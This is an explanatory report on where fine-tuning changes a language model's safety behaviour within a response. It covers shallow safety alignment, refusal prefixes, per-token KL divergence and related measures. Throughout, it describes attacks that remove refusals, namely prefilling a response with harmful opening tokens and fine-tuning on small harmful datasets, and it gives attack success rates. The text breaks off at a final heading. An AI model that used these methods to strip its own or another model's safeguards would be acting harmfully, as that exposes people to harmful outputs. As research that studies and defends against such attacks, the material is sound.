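# How deep into a response fine-tuning changes a language model's safety behaviour: benign and harmful training compared

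## Background: how refusals begin and how further training weakens them

A large language model becomes a chat assistant through several rounds of training. In the later rounds it learns, among other things, to decline harmful requests, such as those for malware or instructions for building a bomb. Companies and hobbyists often train the finished model further on their own data to adapt it to a job such as summarising conversations or writing database queries. This extra training weakens the refusals when the new data are harmful, and often even when they are harmless.

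Most refusals are recognisable from their first few words, so changing how a model starts its answers could undo its safety even if its predictions for the rest of the answer stayed the same. This report examines where in a response each kind of further training changes the model, and whether those changes are what make it less safe.

### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. Given a prompt and the response so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program uses these probabilities to pick one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so each token in the response takes one run.

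Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the response, $y_t$ for the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ for all the response tokens before it. The probability that a model $\pi$ produces the whole response is then a product with one factor per token:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Training can change one factor and leave the others almost unchanged. Suppose a model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.5 as the first word of its answer to a harmful request, and safety training cuts this to 0.0005. Every answer that begins with "Sure" is now a thousand times less likely, but the model's predictions for what follows "Sure" are unchanged. Anyone who supplies that first word therefore gets the old behaviour back. This technique, in which the user fixes the first tokens of a response and the model continues it, is called prefilling.

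### From base model to aligned model

Pre-training on a large body of text produces a base model, which predicts plausible continuations and has no particular tendency to refuse. Developers then train it to follow instructions and to decline harmful ones. The result, before any further fine-tuning, is the aligned model. For example, Meta's Llama-2-7B is a base model and Llama-2-7B-Chat is its aligned counterpart. Google's Gemma-7B and Gemma-7B-IT are another such pair.

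One standard method is supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects prompts with target responses, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to make those responses more probable. For a dataset $D$ it minimises the loss

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[-\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

The logarithm turns the product into a sum over positions, and the terms can differ greatly in size. A target token that the model gives a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one with a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training therefore pushes the model to change most at positions where the target is still improbable.

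Anyone who later fine-tunes the aligned model can use the same loss with different data. Benign fine-tuning uses data with no harmful content, such as a chat between two friends paired with a one-sentence summary. Harmful fine-tuning uses harmful requests paired with compliant answers, such as a request for a phishing email followed by the email.

### Both kinds of data weaken refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested both benign and harmful training. To measure the effect on safety, they assembled 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit in their usage policies. Later work calls this test HEx-PHI. GPT-4 receives the policy, the instruction and the response, and scores the response's harmfulness from 1 to 5.

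The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of instructions that receive a response with the top score of 5, so an answer that complies halfway and scores 4 does not count. The term comes from work on deliberate attacks, but this report also uses it for results after benign fine-tuning, where there is no attacker.

Fine-tuning for five passes over 100 harmful examples raised the attack success rate (ASR) of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 0.3% to 80.0%, and that of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo from 1.8% to 91.8%. Ten examples were enough to raise the rates to 50.0% and 88.8%, respectively. For Llama-2, the ten-example run took five weight updates.

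The benign runs did less damage, but every one did some. One pass over Alpaca, a widely used collection of everyday instructions and answers, raised the ASR from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Dolly, a similar collection, raised it to 12.1% and 23.9%, respectively.

The harmful and benign runs differed in more than their training data, so the gap between their figures can't be attributed to the data alone. The harmful runs made five passes over their data, compared with one for the benign runs, and used a learning rate two and a half times as high for Llama-2. The system prompts (the standing instructions placed before each conversation) also differed.

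One dataset in the same study, ten hand-written conversations with no toxic content, fits neither category well. It trained the model to call itself an "Absolutely Obedient Agent" and to open its answers to ordinary requests with a fixed phrase of agreement. The ASR rose from zero to as much as 87.3% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Much of what the examples taught was how to begin an answer, but the test prompts also addressed the model by its new name, so the rise cannot be attributed to the opening phrase alone.

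Benign fine-tuning has also weakened the safety of models released after 2023. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, made Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct substantially less safe, though harmful data reduced their safety more.

### Refusals have stock openings

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2025, first released as a preprint in June 2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues proposed an explanation for why so little further training can undo so much safety training. They argued that safety training has changed the base model's output distribution mainly at the first few tokens of the response, just enough to produce a basic refusal. They call this shallow safety alignment and argued that current models have it. Below, "opening tokens" means roughly the first five tokens of a response, and "later tokens" means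 the rest.

Refusals often begin with the same few words. On HEx-PHI, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with either "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma-1.1-7B-IT opened with "I am unable" in 96.7%. A stock opening like these is called a refusal prefix.

Newer models of modest size show much the same pattern. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) found in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* that Qwen2.5-7B began 87 of its 91 refusals to one set of harmful prompts with "I'm sorry, but I". They also built a detector that compares the opening of a response with a list of known refusal prefixes, and tested it on seven models, including Qwen3.8-27B and three versions of Gemma 4. The share of refusals it missed ranged from about 2.5% for Llama-3.1-8B to about 20% for Qwen2.5-7B.

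Most of the missed refusals opened with a deflection, some pushback or a wording that was not on the list. Only 4.3% began as if to comply and declined later, though responses were at most 128 tokens long, so any refusal after that point would not show up. Even a single opening token can be a strong sign of refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) found that in Llama-3.1-8B the token "I" opens the large majority of refusals and almost no compliant answers. In Qwen3-8B, the same is true of the token "As".

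Those opening words are the first visible sign of a refusal, but the model's internal state already makes a refusal likely before they appear. Howard and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations at the last token of the prompt, before any output exists. It predicted whether a refusal would follow with an AUROC of at least 0.992 on all seven models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

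### What a refusal prefix does to a base model

If the opening matters so much, even a model with no safety training should behave better when its response begins with a refusal. Qi, Panda and colleagues tested this by starting the two base models' answers to the HEx-PHI instructions with refusal prefixes and letting the models complete them. The table gives the share of harmful responses.

| Prefilled opening | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
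|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

A two-word prefix removes most of the harmful responses, and a longer, more explicit one removes nearly all of them. In the preprint's introduction, the team wrote that prefilling "I cannot fulfill" is enough to make a base model as safe as an aligned one. This slightly overstates the results, since the aligned models produced no harmful responses with the same prefix. The introduction to the published version omits the claim.

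The effect probably arises because, in ordinary writing, a sentence that starts by declining a request rarely goes on to fulfil it, and a base model has learned this from its pre-training text. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, measured this tendency to continue a response as it began in the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They took 256 harmful instructions, each with a ready-made refusal and a ready-made harmful answer, and recorded the probability that the base model gave to each token. For both refusals and harmful answers, the probability climbed sharply after the first few positions and then settled at a much higher level.

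A harmful opening can therefore also lead an aligned model to continue with a harmful answer. When Qi, Panda and colleagues prefilled the aligned models' responses with the first tokens of a harmful answer, the attack success rate (ASR) rose from near zero to over 50% as they prefilled more tokens.

The experiment on base models shows that a training process could get most of the benefit of safety training by changing only the first few predictions. To find out whether developers' actual safety training has taken this shortcut, one has to compare an aligned model with its own base model at each position in the response.

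### Where aligned and base models differ

For this comparison, Qi, Panda and colleagues needed harmful answers that contained no refusal. They used a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with its safeguards removed to write one for each of the 330 HEx-PHI instructions. They then ran the aligned and the base model over the same answers and computed the KL divergence between their next-token distributions at each position. This divergence is zero when the distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. In both the Llama and the Gemma pair, it was far higher over the first few tokens of an answer than over later ones.

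Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, found a profile of the same shape for Llama-3.1-8B. The divergence was about 1.8 at early positions and fell to about 0.5 later, so it was mainly, but not only, at the opening tokens.

Lyu and colleagues have since defined the idea formally, with two conditions. Up to some early position, the aligned model's next-token distribution must match that of the safety-training data to within a small KL divergence. Beyond some later position, it must lie within a small distance of the base model's distribution. How small these differences must be is a choice, so shallowness in real models is a matter of degree.

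These profiles may not reflect safety training alone, because an aligned model has also learned to follow instructions and to write in the style of a chat assistant. Bach and colleagues looked at the tokens that the base model favoured more than the aligned model did, and found mostly punctuation, formatting and common words. Qi, Panda and colleagues cite earlier work by Lin and colleagues, which found that the differences between aligned and base models also faded as the text went on in a setting unrelated to safety. Some of the peak at the opening tokens may therefore come from chat training in general. The evidence linking the opening tokens to safety in particular comes from the prefix experiment.

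Safety training can also change the later tokens of a response. Ordinary safety training changes them little, partly because its data contain hardly any responses that begin harmfully and then turn to a refusal. *SAVeR²* (2026) describes a different kind of safety training, for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. On safety prompts, the trained model's divergence from its base model stayed high across the whole response, while on general prompts it stayed very low.

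For conventionally trained models, though, the 2024 picture suggests a simple reason why fine-tuning is so destructive. If most of the safety is concentrated in the opening tokens, further training has to change only a few predictions to remove it, and five gradient steps might well be enough. But later training may not remove safety at the same positions where safety training added it. Harmful examples contain entire compliant answers, so they could change the later tokens as well. A dataset of summaries contains neither refusals nor harmful compliance, so it is less clear why training on it should affect the opening of a refusal at all. Is the loss of safety also concentrated in the opening tokens, and is this true for both kinds of data?

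## What per-token divergence measures and what it can miss

To find where fine-tuning changes a response, researchers usually compute the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and aligned models at each token position, as they did for aligned and base models. The shape of the curve depends on several choices the researchers make, and a peak does not always mark where the model lost its safety.

### Definition and chain rule

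Write $\pi_\theta$ for the fine-tuned model and $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ for the aligned model it started from. For a prompt $x$ and a partial response $y_{<t}$, the per-token divergence at position $t$ is

$$D_t(x, y_{<t}) = \sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \, \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $v$ runs over every token in the vocabulary. For each possible next token, the formula takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. It then averages these logarithms, giving each token the weight that the fine-tuned model assigns to it. The result has no upper limit. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. If the fine-tuned model is certain of a token to which the aligned model gave a probability of 0.5, $D_t$ is 0.69 nats. If the aligned model gave that token only 0.01, $D_t$ is 4.6 nats.

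The probability of a whole response is a product over positions, so the logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities for it is a sum over positions. Averaging that sum over the responses that the fine-tuned model writes gives the chain rule:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_t(x, y_{<t})\right]$$

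Here $|y|$ includes the end-of-response token. The left side is the divergence between the two models' distributions over entire responses, so the profile of $D_t$ splits that total by position. This only works if the fine-tuned model generated the text.

Nobody can compute the left side exactly, because there are infinitely many possible responses, so researchers estimate it from samples. The simplest estimate averages the log ratios of the tokens the model produced. It is noisy and can be negative, which the true value never is. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) replaced each log ratio with the exact divergence at that step, computed over the whole vocabulary. They proved that the new estimate is still correct on average and that its variance is never larger than that of the simplest estimate.

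### A response in two steps

To see what such a profile can reveal about safety, suppose a response to a harmful request involves only two choices. The model first either refuses or starts to comply. If it starts to comply, it then either continues harmfully or switches to refusing.

Let the aligned model start to comply with probability 0.01 and, once started, continue harmfully with probability 0.9. Its total probability of a harmful response is 0.009. Now suppose that fine-tuning raises the first figure to 0.9 and leaves the second alone. The harmful total rises to 0.81, and the divergence at the first step is

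$$D_1 = 0.9 \log \frac{0.9}{0.01} + 0.1 \log \frac{0.1}{0.99} \approx 3.82 \text{ nats}$$

while $D_2$ is zero.

A different aligned model might usually stop complying after it has started, continuing harmfully with a probability of only 0.03. The same change to the first step would then bring the total probability of a harmful response to 0.027. To reach 0.81, fine-tuning would also have to raise the probability of continuing harmfully from 0.03 to 0.9, which gives a $D_2$ of about 2.83 nats when the response has started to comply.

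| Aligned model (start, continue) | What fine-tuning changes | Harmful total | $D_1$ | $D_2$ after a compliant start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.9 | Start rises to 0.9 | 0.009 → 0.81 | 3.82 | 0 |
| 0.01, 0.03 | Start rises to 0.9 | 0.0003 → 0.027 | 3.82 | 0 |
| 0.01, 0.03 | Both rise to 0.9 | 0.0003 → 0.81 | 3.82 | 2.83 |

The top two rows have identical divergence profiles, yet one model is harmful in 81% of cases and the other in under 3%. How deep a harmful change goes therefore depends on how far into the response the aligned model's protection extends. If a fine-tuned model is harmful but differs from its aligned model only at the opening tokens, the aligned model had little protection beyond those tokens.

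Training can also change a model more than necessary. For instance, harmful fine-tuning might also raise the first model's second figure from 0.9 to 0.99. That would add about 0.07 nats at the second step and raise the harmful total from 0.81 to 0.89. Most of the damage would still come from the first step, although the change at the second step would be real.

### Direction, reference and text

KL divergence is not symmetric, so the order of the models matters. Suppose the aligned model gives a token a probability of 0.0001 and the fine-tuned model gives it 0.1. The divergence of the fine-tuned model from the aligned one is about 0.60 nats, while the reverse is about 0.10. The first direction is high where the fine-tuned model often does something the aligned model almost never did, and the reverse is high where the fine-tuned model has nearly stopped doing something the aligned model did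 often. For the first step of the two-step example, the two directions give 3.82 and 2.22.

*Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) studied how reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers changes a model's predictions. It avoided the choice by using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the midpoint between the two and averages the results. This measure is symmetric and never exceeds 0.69 nats, so a few extreme positions can't dominate an average. It also stays finite when researchers keep only the most probable tokens, whereas KL divergence can become infinite if a token is kept for one model but not the other. However, it gives large changes similar scores. The changes that score 3.82 and 2.83 in the two-step example score about 0.50 and 0.46 here.

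The choice of reference model also matters. Suppose the base model in the example starts to comply with probability 0.9 and continues with probability 0.9. The fine-tuned model in the table's top row is then identical to the base model, although it is 3.82 nats from the aligned model at the first step. Divergence from the aligned model measures how much fine-tuning changed the model, but a comparison with the base model is needed to determine whether fine-tuning restored old behaviour or produced something new.

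The choice of conditioning text, meaning the prompt and partial response on which the two models are compared, can have an even larger effect. Take the table's bottom row, where both steps change, and assume that the models behave identically after a refusal. The average divergence at the second step is then:

- 2.83 nats on a fixed harmful answer;
- 2.55 nats on the fine-tuned model's own responses, 90% of which start to comply;
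- 0.03 nats on the aligned model's own responses, 1% of which start to comply;
- zero on a refusal.

All four figures describe the same pair of models. The chain rule calls for the fine-tuned model's own responses, which also reflect what its users will see. A fixed harmful answer makes it easier to compare several models, because the text is the same for each. But if another model wrote that answer, some of the divergence may come from how the two models handle an unfamiliar style. A fixed refusal shows whether a model that has begun to decline would keep declining.

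Qi, Panda and colleagues used different text for their two main comparisons. They compared aligned and base models on fixed harmful answers, but compared fine-tuned and aligned models on the fine-tuned model's own replies to the HEx-PHI instructions. Both divergence profiles can show where a change is concentrated, but their heights are not directly comparable.

### Four meanings of depth

Researchers call safety, or the loss of it, "shallow" or "deep" in at least four senses. The terms can refer to the positions where the output distribution changes, the positions where a change causes harm, how far into a response safety training still has an effect, or which layers of the network change. $D_t$ measures only the first of these.

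One has to intervene to find where a change causes harm. *Sparse but Critical* had the original model write solutions to competition mathematics problems, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models diverged strongly. With Qwen2.5-32B, replacing an average of 38 tokens per response, under 4% of the total, raised accuracy from about 8% to over 25%, which matched the trained model. Replacing 29 of the trained model's tokens with the original model's choices lowered accuracy back to about 8%.

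In that experiment, the positions with high divergence accounted for most of the effect. This may not hold for safety fine-tuning, which usually trains the model to imitate example answers. When the same team trained Qwen2.5-32B by imitation, divergence was higher across the whole response, though still greatest near the start.

Swapping can also fail to identify a single step as the source of the harm. In the bottom row of the table, changing only the first step raises the harmful total from 0.0003 to 0.027, changing only the second raises it to 0.009, and changing both raises it to 0.81. Nearly all the harm depends on the two changes together.

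Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, proposed a way to measure where a single model decides whether its response will be harmful. Let $h_t$ be the expected harmfulness of the finished response, given its first $t$ tokens. The harm information at position $t$ is the average squared change in this expectation when the model adds that token:

$$I_t = \mathbb{E}\big[(h_t - h_{t-1})^2\big]$$

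These values add up to the total variance in harmfulness. In the two-step example, the first choice accounts for about 90% of the variance in the aligned model that continues with probability 0.9, but only about 3% in the one that continues with probability 0.03. Harm information therefore distinguishes the two aligned models, while the divergence profiles in the top two rows of the table do not.

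This measure describes one model at a time, though, and does not show where two models differ. When fine-tuning raises the first model's starting probability to 0.9, the entire change happens at the first step, but that step then accounts for only 47% of the variance.

Prefilling an aligned model's response with longer and longer stretches of harmful text directly tests how far into the response its safety training extends. Young recommends measuring the probability of a recovery token, such as "Sorry", at several positions. In the two-step example, one aligned model recovers from a compliant start with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.97. Their divergence from a base model would also differ, but the recovery probabilities show directly what that difference means for safety.

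A language model passes every token in the response through the same stack of layers, so a change in one middle layer can alter the first token, the hundredth token or both. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) describes a fine-tuned 7B model in which layers 15 to 19 shifted 25–50% more on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. After fine-tuning, a simple classifier using the model's internal states could still identify harmful requests with a score of 0.98, but a second classifier, used to predict whether the model would refuse or comply, stopped working. Fine-tuning had apparently left the model's recognition of harm intact but disrupted the link from recognition to refusal. These results do not show at which token the response went wrong.

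Other layer measures have the same limit. *SafeCOMM* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) takes the weight difference between an aligned model and its base model as the direction of safety training, then computes how closely each layer's fine-tuning update lies along that direction. *SLDR* (2026) strengthens layers and records whether refusals become more or less common. Both methods help to decide which layers to repair, but neither measures where in a response a layer's effect appears.

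### A late change of style

Suppose an aligned model formats the middle of its answers as a bulleted list 95% of the time, and fine-tuning on chat summaries cuts this to 5%. Where the list would begin, $D_t$ is about 2.65 nats. This is nearly as large as the later change in the bottom row of the table, even though the answers are no more harmful than before.

Changes like this are likely because a model uses the same weights at every position. Young showed that an update that improves safety at the start of a response can also change predictions at later positions, where the response's harmfulness is already determined. Divergence at those positions would be above zero, but the model would be no more likely to recover from a harmful start. Young therefore suggests measuring recovery alongside divergence and warns against treating late divergence as a sign of deep safety.

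The same problem affects the formal definition by Lyu and colleagues, which counts safety as shallow only if the aligned model's predictions late in the response stay close to the base model's. If alignment changed a model's style late in the response but did not teach it to recover, its safety would not count as shallow, even though prefilling would easily defeat it.

### Counting the tokens that the base model favours

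Bach and colleagues made a related objection to KL divergence. Because it averages over the entire vocabulary, it gives the size of a change without showing which tokens changed. They proposed looking instead at base-favoured tokens, which are those that the base model considers more probable than the aligned model does:

$$B_t = \{v : \pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) > \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})\}$$

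They counted these tokens as the models generated responses to harmful HEx-PHI requests with an opening designed to get past a refusal, and to ordinary instructions from Dolly.

| Position in the response | Harmful requests | Ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|
| First three tokens | 45 | 30 |
| After about 15 tokens | 35 | 25 |

The team concluded that the later tokens keep some of the base model's preferences because safety training never finished changing them. The count of base-favoured tokens is weak evidence for this because it measures disagreement between the two models. At a position that training left untouched, the models would agree and there would be no base-favoured tokens, so a high count can't by itself show that training was incomplete.

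The count also ignores the size of each difference. A token whose probability falls from 0.9 to 0.01 counts the same as one whose probability falls from 0.0002 to 0.0001. This may be why the count on harmful requests dropped by only about a fifth between the early and late positions, while the KL divergence fell by more than two thirds.

Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so counts of 25 to 45 presumably cover only a short list of likely tokens. The two models also came from different releases, with Llama-3.1-8B as the base and Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the aligned model, which may account for some of the disagreement.

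Bach and colleagues tested whether these base-favoured tokens affect behaviour by lowering their scores at each step as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote, in proportion to the gap between the two models. With four tokens of a harmful answer prefilled, this cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 47.5% to 0.2%. The result is good evidence that pushing a model away from its base model's preferences can restore refusals. But the intervention also raised the divergence from the base model to 6–10 nats, several times its normal level. The experiment does not show that the number of base-favoured tokens at a position predicts how vulnerable the model is there.

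A simpler answer to the objection is to keep the individual terms of the sum in $D_t$. They show which tokens gained or lost probability and how much each contributed. One still has to judge whether those tokens matter for safety, most directly by changing them and seeing how the response continues.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) combines the two kinds of evidence. It trains a model to write an assessment of the request and a decision before replying. The researchers compared the models' predictions token by token, then overwrote the decision and checked the reply. Changing the decision made replies safer or less safe, depending on the direction of the change. Training had also made the reply itself more resistant, so safety did not depend on the decision alone.

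### Small changes that add up

A change that barely shows in the divergence at any one token can still have a large effect over a whole response. Suppose an aligned model has begun a harmful answer and has a 2% chance of abandoning it at each of the next 200 tokens. It will finish the answer only 1.8% of the time. If fine-tuning cuts that chance to 0.2% per token, it will finish 67% of the time.

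The divergence at each position is about 0.014 nats. The later part of the curve would look flat on a graph scaled to fit an opening peak of 3.82 nats, but by the chain rule these divergences add up to an expected 2.2 nats over the 200 tokens. A sum over the later tokens would reveal the change, and a prefilling test would show its effect on safety.

### Averages over mixed responses

Published divergence profiles usually average over many responses, and the average may resemble none of them. In *Sparse but Critical*, average divergence was highest near the start of a response, fell in the middle and rose slightly at the end, but individual responses had sharp spikes scattered throughout. Young notes that the positions where harm is decided also vary from one prompt to another, and offers no rule for combining them into one measure of depth.

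Differences in response length can make the average divergence change with token position even when it is constant within each response. Suppose a sample contains 80 refusals of 50 tokens each, with a divergence of 0.1 nats at every token, and 20 harmful answers of 300 tokens each, with a divergence of 0.6 nats at every token. The average is 0.2 nats for the first 50 tokens, then rises to 0.6 because only the harmful answers are longer than that.

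Amini and colleagues treat a finished response as if it kept repeating its end marker, so the two models' predictions match exactly from then on. The average divergence then falls to 0.12 instead of jumping to 0.6. The Qwen team instead divided each position by the length of its response. This lines up the endings but blurs the opening tokens, since five tokens make up 10% of a 50-token refusal and under 2% of a 300-token answer.

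The mix of responses is a particular problem when comparing harmful with benign fine-tuning, because a model may comply with most harmful requests after harmful fine-tuning but still refuse most of them after benign fine-tuning. Suppose both kinds of training produce the same divergence as before, 0.6 nats on compliant answers and 0.1 on refusals. If 85% of responses comply after harmful fine-tuning and 15% after benign, the averages over the first 50 tokens are about 0.53 and 0.18. Harmful training would appear to change the model three times as much, even though the divergence on each kind of response was the same. A fair comparison has to average compliant answers and refusals separately, or run both fine-tuned models on the same fixed text.

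## What harmful fine-tuning changes, early and late

Training on harmful examples changes a model's predictions most at the opening tokens. With few examples, training may need to change little else, because many aligned models will complete a harmful answer once it has begun. With a thousand examples or more, predictions at later tokens change too, and the model often carries out a harmful request even when its answer opens with a refusal.

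### Six updates on 100 examples

Qi, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with compliant answers, taken from the 2023 study. They used a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ and batches of 64 examples, so six weight updates make three or four passes over the data. The attack success rate (ASR) on HEx-PHI climbed within those six updates:

| Weight updates | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
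|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 1.5% | 22.4% | 76.4% | 87.9% |

Part of the jump between the second and fourth updates may come from how the team sampled responses. At each position they drew only from the most probable tokens that together held 60% of the probability. If a refusal's first word had a probability above 0.6, every response began with it, even if a compliant opening had become much more probable than before. The underlying probabilities may therefore have changed more smoothly than the ASR did.

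The team also measured three quantities at each token position, including the loss averaged over the 100 training pairs. At the start of fine-tuning, this loss was much higher at the first few tokens than later in the answer, because the aligned model assigned compliant openings very low probability.

The gradient of a token's loss gives the direction in which that token pushes the model's weights, and the gradient's norm gives the strength of the push. On the same 100 pairs, this norm was also much larger at the first few tokens.

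They measured the per-token divergence, by contrast, on the fine-tuned model's own responses to the HEx-PHI instructions. Within a few updates, the fine-tuned and aligned models differed strongly at the first few tokens and much less at later ones. Unlike the loss and gradient profiles, which show how the training data push the model, this divergence profile shows how the model's responses changed on requests it was not trained on.

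However, the divergence curves for different stages are measured on different text. After two updates, more than three quarters of the responses still scored below 5 for harmfulness, and many of those were presumably refusals. After six updates, nearly nine in ten had the top score. If divergence at later positions is higher after six updates than after two, some of the increase may reflect the switch from refusals to harmful answers.

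### Why improbable tokens produce large gradients

A language model gives every token $v$ a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities $\pi(v)$. When the loss is the negative log probability of the target token, its derivative is $\pi(v) - 1$ with respect to the target's logit and $\pi(v)$ with respect to any other logit.

Suppose there are only two possible tokens and the target has probability $p$. The gradient is then $(p-1,\ 1-p)$, and its norm is

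$$\sqrt{(p-1)^2 + (1-p)^2} = \sqrt{2}\,(1-p)$$

With a two-token vocabulary, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits has norm $\sqrt{2}(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the target token. The norm is 1.40 at $p = 0.01$ and 0.14 at $p = 0.9$, so the gradient is ten times as large for the improbable target. With a full vocabulary, the norm lies between $1-p$ and $\sqrt{2}(1-p)$. It approaches the upper limit when one wrong token holds nearly all the remaining probability, which is roughly the case when an aligned model is about to open with "I cannot".

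The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is bounded, although the loss is not. If the target's probability falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the loss doubles from 4.6 to 9.2, but the norm of this gradient rises only from 1.40 to 1.41. The gradients that Qi, Panda and colleagues measured also depend on how strongly each weight affects the logits, so this calculation explains the shape of their profile but not its exact values.

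Each later token usually produces a smaller gradient, but there are many more of them. Take a 300-token answer in which each of the first five tokens has a probability of 0.01 and each of the others 0.9. The gradient norms add up to about 7 for the first five tokens and 42 for the rest. If all the gradients pointed the same way, the later tokens would dominate the update. But the later gradients probably cancel to a large extent, because harmful answers on different subjects share opening phrases but little of their later wording. A profile of average norms can't show whether they cancel, because it records only the size of each gradient, not its direction.

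The calculation also suggests that, as training continues, a larger share of any further change should occur later in the response. Once the compliant opening has become probable, its gradient shrinks and is no longer larger than those of the later tokens.

### Which opening words change

Newer models also lose their refusal openings quickly. *GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned three models on a mixture of harmful answers and chat summaries, and tracked the most probable first word of their responses to harmful requests. At the start, that word was "I" for every request in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and for about 85% of requests in Qwen2.5-7B. "Sure" replaced it within 10 to 15 updates in Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5, and within 20 to 25 in Llama-2.

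This might suggest that harmful fine-tuning works by replacing the first word of a response. To test something close to that, the team rewrote every harmful training answer to begin with "I can help with this." The models' refusals already began with "I", so the first target word should have produced almost no gradient.

Fine-tuning on the rewritten data weakened safety just as much as fine-tuning on the original answers. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the rewritten data raised the ASR from 4% to 100%, compared with 98% for the original answers. Hu and colleagues count any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, which is a looser standard than a top harmfulness score. But GPT-4.1 also rated the responses 4.98 out of 5 for harmfulness on average, so the model was producing harmful content as well as omitting the usual refusal phrases.

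Harmful fine-tuning doesn't have to change the first word of a response. The change could still be confined to the opening tokens, because "I can help" and "I cannot help" differ at the second word. But the logit for "Sure" also rose considerably, even though none of the harmful answers began with it, which suggests that the model became more likely to comply in general rather than just learning the phrase in its training data.

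In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) looked at refusal words throughout the response. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer harmful questions and compared its token probabilities with its base model's at every position. They kept the 50 tokens whose probabilities were, on average, furthest above the base model's. The top ten include "I", "cannot", "provide" and "assistant", but also "or", "but" and a comma.

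To see whether these tokens affect safety, the team changed their logits while Qwen2.5-7B was answering harmful requests. Adding 5 to each logit cut the ASR from 33.5% to 0.5%, whereas doing the same to 50 random tokens gave an ASR of 35.0%. Banning the original 50 tokens raised the ASR only to 41.5%.

Wang and colleagues conclude that safety depends strongly on these 50 tokens. The ban is weaker evidence for that than the boost, since most responses that had been safe stayed safe without them. But the boost makes "I" and "cannot" more likely at every step, so some of the apparent gain in safety could come from responses too garbled to be harmful.

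They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on school mathematics problems mixed with harmful examples. Over successive passes through the data, the model's average confidence in the 50 tokens fell alongside its safety. They built a defence on this finding, PACT, which tries to prevent the fall in confidence. It is unclear whether the fall in confidence made the model less safe or resulted from it, because a model that has stopped refusing is less likely to use "cannot" anywhere in its answer. The average also combines all positions, so it doesn't show whether confidence fell mainly at the opening or across the whole response.

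### Did the later tokens have to change?

In the 2024 experiment, the divergence at later tokens was smaller than at the opening, but it was not zero. One reason it could stay small is that the aligned model offered little resistance there in the first place. Qi, Panda and colleagues prefilled the unmodified Llama-2-7B-Chat with the start of a harmful answer and let it continue:

| Harmful tokens prefilled | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
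|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR of the unmodified model | 42.1% | 51.5% | 56.1% | 57.0% |

Prefilling five tokens raised the attack success rate from near zero to 42.1%, and going from 20 to 40 tokens added less than a percentage point. Training on answers that start harmfully and then turn to a refusal brings all four rates below 5%. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) describes a similar prefilling test on 100 requests from AdvBench, another collection of harmful instructions, and also concludes that protection at the start of a response is not enough.

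Harmful fine-tuning may also change more than how Llama-2 starts its answers. After six updates, the fine-tuned model's attack success rate (ASR) was 87.9%, compared with at most 57% for the unmodified model when its answers were prefilled with a harmful opening. If fine-tuning had changed only the opening, one might expect the two rates to be similar.

Fine-tuning may account for the difference by making the model more likely to continue harmfully. The model's own new openings may also have led to harmful answers more reliably than the prefilled ones, which came from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and, at five tokens, might be no more than a heading. Telling these explanations apart would require giving both models the same opening and comparing what follows.

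### When a refusal no longer stops the answer

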